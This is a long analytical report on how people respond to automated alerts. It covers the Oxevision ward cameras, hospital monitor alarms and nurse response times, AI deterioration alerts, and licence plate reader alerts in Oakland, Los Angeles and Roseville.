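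The families' lawyers want more than a consent requirement. In December 2025, Brenda Campbell KC asked the inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust safely stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. The chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, replied that she would seek more evidence first. At a hearing on 20 October 2026, Peter Mant KC, representing more than 70 bereaved families, asked her to recommend suspending the system on psychiatric wards across England. He argued that staff had used remote monitoring instead of visiting patients. *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026), by the mental health network NSUN, also calls for all NHS services to stop using the system immediately. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have separately asked the data protection regulator to investigate whether the system handles patients' data lawfully.

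Lampard has said she would make interim recommendations if she identified issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). No decision on Oxevision appears to have been made public by early December 2026. If she recommends suspending it, the wards will need enough staff to do the rounds that the cameras replaced. On Chelmer ward in 2022, switching off the tablets would have removed the only prompt alerting staff that Hart had been out of sight too long, and would not by itself have brought anyone to her door.

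## Alarms from hospital bedside monitors

Unlike Oxevision, bedside monitors in general hospitals sound an alarm when a patient's pulse or breathing becomes dangerous. Researchers have filmed nurses answering these alarms, and the recordings provide some of the most precise timings of what people do after an alert.

### How an alarm reaches a nurse

A monitor takes readings from sensors on the patient, such as chest electrodes and a finger clip that estimates oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen). According to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, an alarm goes off when a reading stays above or below a set limit for a few seconds. Other software looks for dangerous heart rhythms. Monitors also raise technical alarms, for instance when an electrode comes loose.

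A nurse outside the room may hear the alarm, see a light blinking above the door or get word from a colleague at the central monitoring station. Many hospitals also send alarms to the nurse's phone or pager through middleware, software that applies the hospital's rules about whom to alert about what, and when. AAMI (2017), an American association for medical instrumentation, gives several examples. A nurse wearing protective clothing in another patient's room declines an alarm about a heart rate of 224, and the software passes it to the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Another patient's oxygen saturation dips to 88% but recovers within 30 seconds, so the software sends no alert. An alarm about loose electrodes goes first to a care assistant, then to the nurse a minute later if the assistant has not dealt with it. If a patient's heart has no electrical activity, the software immediately alerts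 both the nurse and the charge nurse.

These rules can create new problems. AAMI asks whether one charge nurse could handle every alarm that other nurses decline, and notes that some pagers cannot confirm that a message has arrived. Wording also matters, because a message such as "HR = 224" shows how far the heart rate has passed the limit, while "HR > 200" shows only that it has.

### Ten minutes for most alarms

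In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) studied 551 hours of video recorded between July 2014 and November 2015 in a medical unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The video covered 100 children and 38 nurses. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, about 21 an hour. Of these, 50 (0.4%) were actionable, or about one every 11 hours.

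The researchers timed nurses' responses to alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and alarms, they found a median of 10.4 minutes, meaning that half of the responses took longer. Some summaries wrongly call this figure a mean. A few very long waits would raise a mean a great deal but hardly change a median. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, gives an average of seven minutes and does not explain the difference.

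Response times varied widely with the patient, the nurse and the alarm. The medians below come from Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) and *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review, and the figures for hours worked come from McKnight's.

| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |
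| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 minutes | Two or more: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Patient's earlier alarms | Some needed intervention: 5.5 minutes | None did: 10.7 minutes |
| Patient's care | Complex care service: 5.3 minutes | General paediatrics: 11.1 minutes |
| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 minutes | Present: 11.7 minutes |
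| Time into the shift | Second hour: 6.1 minutes | Eighth hour: 14.1 minutes |

Nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia interprets this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

That is probably true, but researchers' definition of an actionable alarm may exaggerate it. In the group's earlier study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Suppose a child's oxygen level dips for three minutes and then recovers. A nurse who arrives after 30 seconds may reposition the child, which makes the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes, there is nothing to do, and a reviewer may well classify the same alarm as non-actionable. If the 2017 study used the same definition, some alarms may have counted as actionable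 because a nurse came quickly.

Fifty alarms are also too few to rule out occasional serious delays. Even if nurses had answered all 50 promptly, the true share of late responses could be as high as about 6%.

### Fatigue or triage?

An earlier study by the same group, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues' *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), had found what looked like alarm fatigue. The researchers filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in a children's intensive care unit and half on a general ward. About 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on the ward. The researchers counted a response when a nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

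The researchers then counted how many non-actionable alarms each patient had produced in the two hours before an alarm that might be critical.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
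| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, responses slowed at every level. On the ward, the median response time was lowest for the patients with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower, and one alarm in ten went unanswered for more than an hour. Ward nurses apparently answered many of these patients' alarms at the usual speed but left others for a very long time. The figures for patients with 80 or more alarms are the least certain, because they are based on 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

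Bonafide and colleagues wrote that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for other factors. A child with 80 alarms in two hours may be a restless baby whose sensor keeps slipping and whose nurse has already checked three times. The nurse may also be busier than usual. The 2017 study adjusted for such differences and found that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, Healio reports. This seriously weakens the earlier finding for the ward, but the 2017 study did not include intensive care, where the earlier effect was clearer.

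Most of the other results suggest that nurses were triaging. They came fastest for lethal heart rhythms, for children with complex conditions and for children whose earlier alarms had needed treatment. The researchers theorize that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) similarly found that nurses relied on clinical and contextual details when deciding how to respond, and that few of their responses led to treatment. Nurses on the ward filmed for the 2015 study needed such details because the text message gave only a room number and the word "monitor", so they could not tell from it whether a child's oxygen had dipped briefly or the child's heart had stopped.

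Triage does not fully explain response times, which more than doubled between the second and eighth hours of a shift, though the children's risk presumably did not fall over the day. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but nurses may also have fallen behind with other work or come to know their patients better. Nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as those with two or more, probably because of workload and distance. The effect of experience is harder to interpret. Experienced nurses may judge alarms better, or they may have learned from years of needless alarms to expect nothing wrong. Comparing how fast new and experienced nurses reached actionable alarms would help to separate these explanations, but 50 alarms are too few for that.

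Even when nurses triage alarms well, they may be slow to reach a patient who gets worse unexpectedly. Nurses tend to respond slowly when a child has no complex condition, has had no earlier alarm that mattered, and has parents at the bedside, and when it is late in the shift. If that child's oxygen level starts to fall, the alarm won't be for a lethal heart rhythm, so the nurse has no particular reason to hurry. Nurses may reasonably assume that a parent would call for help, but this leaves part of the monitoring to someone who may not recognise the danger and has not agreed to do it. Continuous monitoring is most useful for patients nobody expects to get worse, but nurses learn from experience to discount those patients' alarms.

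### Fewer and later alarms at Dartmouth

Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire tried to make almost every alarm worth answering. It began continuous monitoring on one surgical unit in December 2007 and had extended it to all medical and surgical patients by 2010. George Blike, the hospital's former chief quality officer, compares the system to a car's airbag, which should open in a crash but not whenever the driver brakes hard (*In Conversation with... Susan McGrath, PhD and George Blike, MD*, PSNet, 2023).

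The bedside alarm sounds only after a patient's oxygen saturation has been at or below 80% for 15 seconds, whereas many hospitals use a threshold close to 90%. If the alarm continues for another 15 seconds, the system pages the patient's nurse. After a further minute, it pages several members of the team, and it repeats that page every three minutes until the readings recover. Pulse alarms sound without the initial 15-second delay when the rate is 50 beats a minute or lower, or 140 or higher.

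In *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring* (2022), McGrath, Perreard and colleagues used more than 150,000 hours of readings from 4,744 hospital stays to calculate how many alarms different settings would have produced. The table compares two sets of settings. The first is a version of Dartmouth's in which the 15-second delay also applies to pulse alarms. The second is typical of wards where nurses watch patients more closely. The last column assumes that a nurse can hear the alarms of ten patients.

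| Settings | Oxygen threshold | Pulse limits | Delay | Alarms per patient per day | Alarms a nurse hears in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | 80% | 50 and 140 | 15 seconds | 4.2 | 10 |
| Critical care | 88% | 50 and 140 | None | 83.0 | 185 |
| Monitoring a known condition | 90% | 60 and 120 | None | 320.6 | 789 |

Sending alarms only to the staff responsible for the patient also helps. If every nurse on a 25-bed unit heard every patient's alarms, the figures in the last column would be about two and a half times higher, and the tightest settings would produce almost 2,000 alarms per nurse per shift. Under Dartmouth's settings, a nurse with five patients would get about two pages in 12 hours.

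The delay removes so many alarms because most drops in oxygen are short. In the Dartmouth readings, 59–65% of oxygen alarms lasted less than 15 seconds, depending on the threshold. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. In a real emergency, 15 seconds is a small loss. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% can delay the alarm far longer, because a patient's oxygen level may take hours to fall from one to the other.

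McGrath and colleagues calculated these alarm counts and did not measure how fast nurses responded or how many alarms were actionable. McGrath also consults for Masimo, which makes the monitors, although the company had no part in the study. Not all of the remaining alarms are useful. *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, a report on a trial elsewhere, notes that an earlier Dartmouth study had 4.1 alerts per patient per day, about half of them nuisances such as a sensor coming off.

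The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center reports that after it redesigned the alarms it sends to nurses' phones, nurses received fewer alarms and reached patients in cardiac arrest 15–59% faster. These results suggest that cutting needless alarms can speed up the response to an emergency, which is consistent with the laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms.

### Did patients do better?

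*Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events* (2010) compared the first Dartmouth unit in the 11 months before the system was introduced and the 10 months after. Emergency rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patients discharged, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days. Rates did not change on two other surgical units over the same period, so a hospital-wide improvement is an unlikely explanation. But the hospital did not assign units at random, and the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few events.

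The benefit varied as the system spread. Taenzer and Blike (2012), in *Postoperative Monitoring*, reported improvements on all the surgical units but none on the medical units. Depending on the unit, rescue calls fell by 0% to 65% and transfers to intensive care by 0% to 50%. They consider rescue calls the better measure because transfers also depend on whether intensive care has a free bed.

Opioid painkillers can slow a patient's breathing until it stops. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *The Role of Surveillance Monitoring in Preventing Opioid-Related Deaths* reports that 111,488 patients stayed on units with the surveillance monitoring system over ten years. None died of opioid-related breathing failure while the monitor was in use, and one died while not connected to it. Among 15,209 patients on units still waiting for the system, three died. At that rate, the monitored units would have had about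 22 deaths.

Three deaths are a weak basis for such an estimate, and the hospital may also have changed how it prescribed opioids over the decade. Still, an oxygen alarm should work best for opioid-related breathing failure, because the patient is often asleep and alone, the oxygen level eventually falls, and a nurse who arrives in time can give an antidote. This may also explain why the surgical units gained more, since their patients received more opioids and more than three-quarters of their rescue calls were for breathing problems.

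### What a later alarm can miss

When alarm thresholds are wide, nurses learn about some patients' problems later. Curry and Jungquist (2014), in *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue*, warn that with extreme limits, a nurse can first notice a problem only when the limit is crossed. By then the patient may need emergency treatment and face a higher risk of death. The length of the delay depends on what is wrong with the patient.

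Patients with sepsis or a blood clot in the lung breathe faster at first, which keeps their oxygen saturation normal while they get sicker. Curry and Jungquist conclude that no oxygen threshold gives an early warning of this kind of decline. Raising Dartmouth's threshold to 90% would therefore not catch it early, and a nurse who notices that a patient is short of breath should not be reassured by a normal reading.

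When opioids gradually suppress breathing, an alarm set at 90% oxygen saturation can give a useful early warning that an alarm set at 80% would not. But this works only if the patient is breathing ordinary air, because extra oxygen through a nasal tube can keep the reading high even as carbon dioxide builds up to a dangerous level. A patient who seems to be asleep can have a perfect reading and be impossible to wake, so the nurse has to try to rouse them.

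Sleep apnoea is the strongest reason for a lower alarm threshold. People who have it repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, and their oxygen level drops and recovers each time. An alarm set at 90% would keep sounding for episodes that nearly always end without help. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence* cites a study in which oxygen levels fell to 90% or below in 37% of surgical patients, many of whom were in no immediate danger. Opioids can occasionally stop a patient with sleep apnoea from waking to breathe, and by then the nurse may have learned to ignore the alarm.

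Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the alternative. In intensive care, a nurse is close by, so an earlier alarm can lead to earlier treatment. On a general ward, the usual alternative is a check of vital signs every four hours, and Blike argues in PSNet that an alarm for severe, sustained low oxygen is a huge improvement on that. An alarm set at 90% oxygen saturation would be better if nurses answered it, but Curry and Jungquist report that the noise led many wards to abandon continuous monitoring. For a ward with four or five patients to a nurse, Dartmouth's compromise seems right, provided that nurses keep looking for signs of illness that the monitor cannot detect.

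Nurses helped to choose the threshold, and asked for a higher one than Blike, who wanted it below 80%. Keeping staff committed to it has been harder. Temporary nurses who did not know why the limits were wide reset them, got too many alarms and decided that the system did not work. During the pandemic, many hospitals gave charge nurses patients of their own. If a nurse did not respond, the pager would still have sent the second message to the charge nurse, who might be just as busy and could no longer provide backup.

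### AI alerts and the response attached to them

AI deterioration alerts could recover some of the warning time lost when alarm thresholds are set wide. The software combines data such as vital signs and laboratory results to estimate which patients are likely to get worse. A nurse who answers such an alert may find the patient sitting up and talking, with nothing obvious to treat, so the hospital has to decide beforehand who should respond and what they should do.

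In a 2024 cohort study of 9,938 patients, a hospital tied its model's alerts to a set response, and fewer patients needed an escalation of care, such as a move to intensive care. The study measured the combined effect of the model and the response, so another hospital that used the same software without the response might see no benefit.

A more recent trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, published in January 2026, covered 35,627 general ward admissions over a year. The software raised alerts for 2,906 patients, and clinicians could choose whether to review their treatment. They reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients, just under half, within 24 hours. Of the patients reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other 1,497. A smaller share of them also died in hospital.

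In absolute numbers, the difference is roughly 15 arrests against 31. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, but they grouped patients by what staff did after the alert, and staff may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices. For example, they might have left alone a patient who was already dying. Timing could also bias the comparison. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would count as not reviewed unless the researchers made an exception. This could produce some of the apparent benefit even if reviews achieved nothing.

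Of the 1,497 patients whose alerts led to no recorded response, about 98% did not have an arrest on the ward, so in most cases the lack of a response did no harm that the main outcome would measure. A required review might have prevented some of the 31 arrests that did occur. If the adjusted result reflects a real effect of reviewing patients, reviewing all 1,497 would have prevented about 14 arrests, or one for every 105 extra reviews. This would have added only about four reviews a day across all the wards in the trial.

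The 2024 study and the 2026 trial cannot settle whether a required response works better than an optional one. They used different outcomes and comparisons, and the 2026 trial compared reviewed and unreviewed patients who had all triggered an alert. Pooled results don't settle the question either. *Management and Prediction of Acute Pancreatitis Severity Using AI* cites a meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues in which AI early warning systems reduced deaths, but the studies differed in their patients, models and outcomes. A direct test would give every ward the same software and randomly require some wards to review each alert within a fixed time. Staff responded to nearly half of the optional system's alerts, so such a trial would mainly measure what happens to patients whose alerts would otherwise have gone unanswered.

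## Licence plate alerts in Oakland and Los Angeles

An alert about a stolen car can be out of date within minutes because the car, unlike a hospital patient, keeps moving. A false alert can also do more harm than a false hospital alarm that wastes a nurse's time, because police may order an innocent driver out of a car at gunpoint. Three police departments in California have published figures on how they handle licence plate alerts. Oakland withholds most of its alerts from patrol officers. Los Angeles recorded no action for most of the plates that triggered an alert. Roseville checked its alerts and found that most were wrong.

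### How a camera matches a plate

An automated licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles. Its software turns each plate into text, compares it with a "hot list" of plates the police are looking for, and sends an alert if it finds a match. Oakland's police policy, printed in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June, lets police use state and national lists of stolen and wanted vehicles, alerts about missing people, and the department's own lists for crimes such as burglary and robbery.

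The system also stores plates that match nothing, which Oakland keeps for 30 days. After a robbery, a detective can search these records to see which cars passed a nearby camera. This search involves no alert, although the detective may then add a car to the hot list.

Oakland has 290 fixed cameras from Flock Safety, and officers can receive alerts through a phone app. In one case, a police helicopter crew got an alert about a car linked to a robbery, spotted it from the air and guided officers on the ground towards it. Usually somebody has to drive to where the camera recorded the car and hope it is still nearby.

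Los Angeles relies mostly on plate readers inside police cars. About 1,500 cars have a reader built into their Axon video system, and alerts appear on the car's computer. The officer is already within sight of the vehicle, so no one has to be dispatched and there is little distance to cover, but the officer may have only seconds to decide whether to turn round and follow it. The alert does not immediately show why the plate is on the list, so the officer also has to look that up.

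Before stopping a car because of an alert, an Oakland officer must check the plate in the state's law enforcement database and confirm that the car's plate, make, model and colour match the record. The officer may follow the car in the meantime. Los Angeles policy requires officers to try to verify the record before a stop.

These checks guard against two mistakes. The software may misread a plate, which an officer can discover by looking at it. Or it may read the plate correctly when the hot list is out of date, for example because the owner has recovered a stolen car and nobody has removed the entry. Oakland downloads its general lists at least once a day, so checking the live database catches entries removed since the last download, but not entries that another department has forgotten to remove. In Los Angeles, the city police's manual entries expire after three days, but the county sheriff's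 don't expire automatically.

Some false matches are deliberate. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes Flock's explanation that police sometimes have only part of a plate and want an alert for anything that fits. A hot-list entry for "34 DTM" will therefore flag a car with the plate "34 10 DTM". The company trains officers to notice the difference, but they do not always do so. The Institute for Justice (2026), an advocacy group that lists errors involving plate readers, describes a case in Plymouth, Minnesota, where a misread plate on a test car led police to track a motoring journalist for days and then detain him and his wife in a shop car park.

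### A million alerts in Oakland

Oakland's cameras read plates about 639 million times in 2025 and produced 1,099,837 alerts, or one for every 581 reads.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts in 2025 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 1,700 |
| Another agency's own hot list | 330,905 | 907 |
| Oakland police's own hot list | 111,587 | 306 |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 91 |
| Vehicle linked to a felony | 3,779 | 10 |

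The police department's annual report prints some of these figures in the wrong order and others with an extra digit. For example, the number of felony alerts in 2025 was probably 3,779, but the report appears to give that figure for 2024 and 92,326 for 2025. Official hot lists produced 657,345 alerts in 2025, and subtracting those for stolen plates and stolen vehicles leaves exactly 3,779. The two years are not fairly comparable because the cameras came into use in July 2024, so that year's figures cover only July to December.

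The department kept the alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles "deactivated" because it did not have enough officers to respond. These alerts made up 59% of the total and would have arrived about every 48 seconds. Even if a patrol car had spent only ten minutes on each, responding would have occupied a dozen cars around the clock. Staffing one car around the clock takes about five officers working alone, so roughly 60 of the department's 500 operational officers would have been unavailable for emergency calls, which in many cities already wait for a free car.

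Oakland wanted to receive these alerts only when it had fewer calls to answer. Flock had no feature for this, although the department reported that the company was working on one. The lack of such a simple setting is surprising, given that the city had agreed to pay up to $2.9 million over three years for the system.

"Deactivated" probably overstates what happened. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza, who helped prepare the annual report, spoke at a conference covered in Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026). He said that alerts for stolen vehicles stayed on in the department's Real-Time Operation Center but did not go directly to patrol officers. Staff at the centre looked for stolen cars whose movements suggested robberies or other serious crimes, and passed those on. The two accounts are consistent if the alerts were off for patrol and on for the centre, but neither gives the number of alerts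 that staff reviewed or passed on.

A million alerts can come from far fewer wanted cars, because one stolen car can set off an alert at every camera it passes, for days or weeks. Carscoops (2026) quotes a critic, Bryan Culbertson, who said that thieves had stolen only 3,000 cars in the period and that Flock had sent 70 times as many alerts, which made it "useless noise". His figures imply about 210,000 alerts, close to the number from official hot lists in the second half of 2024. But most of those alerts concerned stolen plates rather than stolen cars, and some of the cars may have come from other cities. His ratio therefore doesn't measure how often alerts repeat for the same car, though he is right that the repetition is a serious problem.

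It is also unclear why stolen plates produced nearly 19 times as many alerts as stolen vehicles. Thieves put stolen plates on other cars to avoid attention, so some of these alerts must have involved criminals. Others may have come from owners who reported one plate stolen and kept driving with the other. Checking a sample of the photographs would show how common each case is.

### Arrests from alerts and arrests from searches

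Oakland police credited licence plate cameras with 162 arrests in 2025, including 35 for robbery, 22 for carjacking and 19 for murder or manslaughter. Officers logged 425 successes altogether. The annual report also gives 425 as the number of leads, but subtracting the other categories from that total leaves only 141.

Its figures for recovered vehicles differ more widely. A summary gives 174, while a breakdown by offence adds up to 25. The larger figure may include the more than 140 cars that police identified and seized under warrants for taking part in sideshows, which are illegal stunt-driving gatherings. If so, few of the 174 were stolen cars returned to their owners. The breakdown lists four arrests but no recovered vehicles for motor vehicle theft, as would be expected if patrol officers received no alerts about stolen cars.

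Many of the 162 arrests came from searches, so dividing them by the 1.1 million alerts would not show how often an alert led to an arrest. In one armed robbery, the robbers had switched plates, and investigators identified the car from earlier sightings. The list also contains only successes. Police policy requires a record of every stop that follows a hot-list alert, but the annual report does not give the number of stops or how many of the 3,779 felony alerts officers reached in time.

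Crime also fell while the cameras were in use. Carjackings dropped from 672 in 2023 to 229 in 2025, and shootings from 1,171 to 595. Oakland made many other changes to its policing in those years, and Police1 notes that Urquiza did not attribute the declines to the cameras alone.

### Missing entries in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, alerts did reach patrol officers. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined what happened to them in August and September 2025. Plate readers in police cars raised 50,183 alerts about 5,911 different plates, an average of more than eight per plate. When several police cars went to the same incident, each could raise an alert about the same vehicle.

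| Result in the review | Number |
|---|---|
| "No action taken" | 4,575 |
| Recorded action did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Plate read correctly, but vehicle not stolen | 161 |
| Stops leading to arrests | 68 stops, 74 arrests |
| Stolen plates found on vehicles not reported stolen | 24 |
| Pursuits | 9 |

These categories overlap, so they do not add up to the number of plates. The first two account for 5,757 of the 5,911 plates, leaving 154, fewer than the number of stolen vehicles recovered.

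The outcome recorded for 77% of the plates was "no action taken". Officers can select this, but the Axon software also records it automatically if they select nothing. The entry could therefore mean that an officer ignored the alert, was already on the way to a stabbing, checked the plate and found nothing to act on, or followed the car, lost it in traffic and forgot to fill in the form. The automatic acknowledgements at Willesden Green similarly hid what staff did.

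Most officers can't have received alerts often enough to be overwhelmed, even though the alerts were not spread evenly and some came from the same parked car or the same incident. The average was about one per police car every two days (50,183 alerts in 61 days across 1,500 cars), compared with about 18 in an eight-hour shift for the station supervisors at Willesden Green. Competing work is a more likely explanation for much of the inaction. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General points out that officers may be dealing with another incident, unable to turn round safely, or out of the car when the alert sounds.

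Even when officers selected an action, the record could be wrong. The software accepts only one action per alert, although a single stop can end with both an arrest and a recovered car. If four police cars attended, their officers might enter four different results, so the reviewers could not reliably tell which officers had made the stop. For arrests, the reviewers checked body-worn video and written reports, which makes the figure of 74 arrests the most dependable in the table.

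The review also covers fewer cameras than some of its figures do. About 140 police cars had a second reader on the roof, made by Motorola, whose software does not record what officers did. The 50,183 alerts came from in-car readers, but the total of 210,568,103 plate reads during the two months also includes the department's other cameras. Dividing the reads by the alerts gives one alert per 4,200 reads, a seventh of Oakland's rate, which understates how often the in-car readers raised alerts.

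### Were 161 innocent drivers pulled over?

The best-known finding from Los Angeles is that in 161 alerts, the software had read the plate correctly but the vehicle was not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, and CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* described 161 traffic stops.

The review found only that officers had accepted the match as accurate and that "subsequent investigations determined the vehicles were not stolen". An investigation could mean a traffic stop, or an officer following the car for a minute while a dispatcher confirmed that the owner had it back. The published figures do not separate the two.

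Some of the 161 drivers were probably stopped, though the number may be well below 161. Of the 68 stops that led to arrests, 46 involved high-risk tactics, in which officers typically call for backup and a helicopter, draw their weapons and order people out of the vehicle. A driver whose car is wrongly listed as stolen could face the same treatment, since officers don't yet know the record is wrong.

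Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave Flock's cameras an error rate of 32.3%, which is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and the 337 recovered vehicles. The calculation leaves out more than 5,000 other plates, and nobody knows how many of those also had outdated records. The article also named the wrong equipment. The alerts came from Axon's in-car cameras, which had read these plates correctly.

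In a response to the review that 404 Media quoted, the police department said that such cases usually happen because another police force or the vehicle's owner has been slow to clear a plate from a hot list. That is plausible, but the department is still responsible for the stop. It knows some entries are out of date, and it can require officers to contact the force that made the entry before drawing their weapons, unless there is immediate danger.

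The police commission approved the review's recommendations on 14 July 2026, according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026). One of them is a standard way of recording stops that begin with an alert, which should eventually show how many innocent drivers police pull over. The department had let its contract with Flock expire three days earlier, mainly because of a dispute over who owns and controls the data. The alerts in the review came from Axon and Motorola systems, and CBS News reported that the contracts with those companies were still active.

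### Roseville's misread plates

In Roseville, near Sacramento, the cameras caused more trouble than the hot lists, the opposite of Los Angeles. The Roseville Police Department reports that of 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches.

The 71% is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. Because wanted cars are rare, even a few false matches can outnumber the correct ones. For example, if 5 of 100,000 passing cars were on the hot list and the software read all 5 correctly, 12 false matches among the rest would make 71% of its alerts wrong.

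Flock blames the way Roseville set up its cameras. According to the Davis Vanguard, which draws on records obtained by Business Insider, the company said the city used older hardware and mounted it higher and farther from traffic than recommended. Roseville also recorded only the backs of vehicles, to avoid photographing drivers' faces. Flock said its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

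That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a match depends on the whole plate. If the software reads each of seven characters correctly 96% of the time and errors are independent, it will read the entire plate correctly only 75% of the time (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75). Errors probably cluster on blurred or dirty plates, which would make the share of plates read correctly higher. Still, buyers should ask for accuracy per plate, and preferably for the share of alerts that are correct on their own streets. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that the company has claimed accuracy of between 93% and 99% at various times.

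Flock also says that Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since 2024. The police have not confirmed this, because their data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In one week of April 2025, a supervisor told the company that 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong. The cameras also missed cars that officers were looking for, including some linked to mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli.

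No misread led to a stop or an arrest, according to the police. Roseville splits the checking between a dispatcher and an officer:

1. The dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle.
3. Officers search the area where the camera saw the car.
4. An officer reads the actual plate and confirms it with the dispatcher.
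5. Officers may stop the car only if the department confirms that there is still an active criminal violation associated with it.

The first step catches most misreads before anyone starts driving, and the second deals with the outdated records that caused trouble in Los Angeles. With no wrongful stop in 1,011 misreads, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, provided the department would have heard about every such stop. This is strong evidence that people can safely use a detector that is usually wrong, if checking is easy and compulsory. The result also fits the chemical plant experiments in which participants could check the alarms.

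The checks must also have allowed some wanted cars to get away, but Roseville does not say how many of the 416 correct alerts led to a stop. Sims notes in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* that state law does not require officers to verify each alert, so other California departments do not have to follow Roseville's example.

Repeated errors could weaken even Roseville's procedure. The cameras misread a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times, and Sims reports that a police supervisor joked about having memorised the plate. The man agreed to remove a cover from it, but the false alerts continued. If the wanted car, whose plate does have an 8, drove past, it would produce the same alert, and a dispatcher who had seen six false ones might dismiss it without opening the photograph.

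### Was Oakland right to switch its alerts off?

Flock and many police departments have said that plate readers help a small force do more. By that standard, Oakland's decision looks like a failure, since the city paid for alerts that its patrol officers never saw. Flock's chief strategy officer, Rahul Sidhu, responded that any department with limited resources would struggle with so many alerts. This is fair to Oakland, but it is a weak defence of the product, because Flock's software sends a new alert each time the same car passes another camera.

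Switching off the alerts for stolen plates was sensible. No department of Oakland's size could chase 1,700 a day, and officers who received them would have learned to ignore their phones and might then have missed some of the ten daily alerts about felony vehicles. A written policy is also better than leaving each officer to decide which alerts to ignore, because the public can see the policy and argue with it. Urquiza said that other departments had turned on many alerts without considering the work they would create. Oakland gave access to investigators first and to patrol later, and he said it never had to reverse a step for lack of resources.

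The case for switching off stolen-vehicle alerts is much weaker. There were only 91 a day, fewer than a third as many as came from Oakland's own hot lists, which stayed on. Many must have been repeats, and if Oakland's cameras produced repeat alerts as often as the in-car readers in Los Angeles, the 91 alerts would represent about 11 different cars a day. The real number could be quite different, because fixed cameras and patrol cars scan traffic in different ways. But a single alert for each car, updated with its latest location, might have been manageable for at least part of the day.

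Some stolen cars are on their way to a more serious crime, even if recovering them may seem less urgent than answering an emergency call. Urquiza described one that the operation centre's staff noticed because its movements suggested robbery. No officers were free to follow it on the first day. When it appeared again the next day, the centre assigned a team to watch it, and the people inside committed a robbery while under surveillance. The suspects then drove to Chinatown and began circling banks, where officers arrested three people and found two guns in the car.

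Urquiza presented this as a success for central review, and in many ways it was, because without that review the car would have been one of dozens of stolen vehicles on that day's list. But when the centre picked out the right car a day before the robbery, it had no team of officers available to send, a problem better software would not have solved. Los Angeles avoids part of this problem by putting cameras in patrol cars, so an alert reaches an officer who is already there, though that officer may also be busy.

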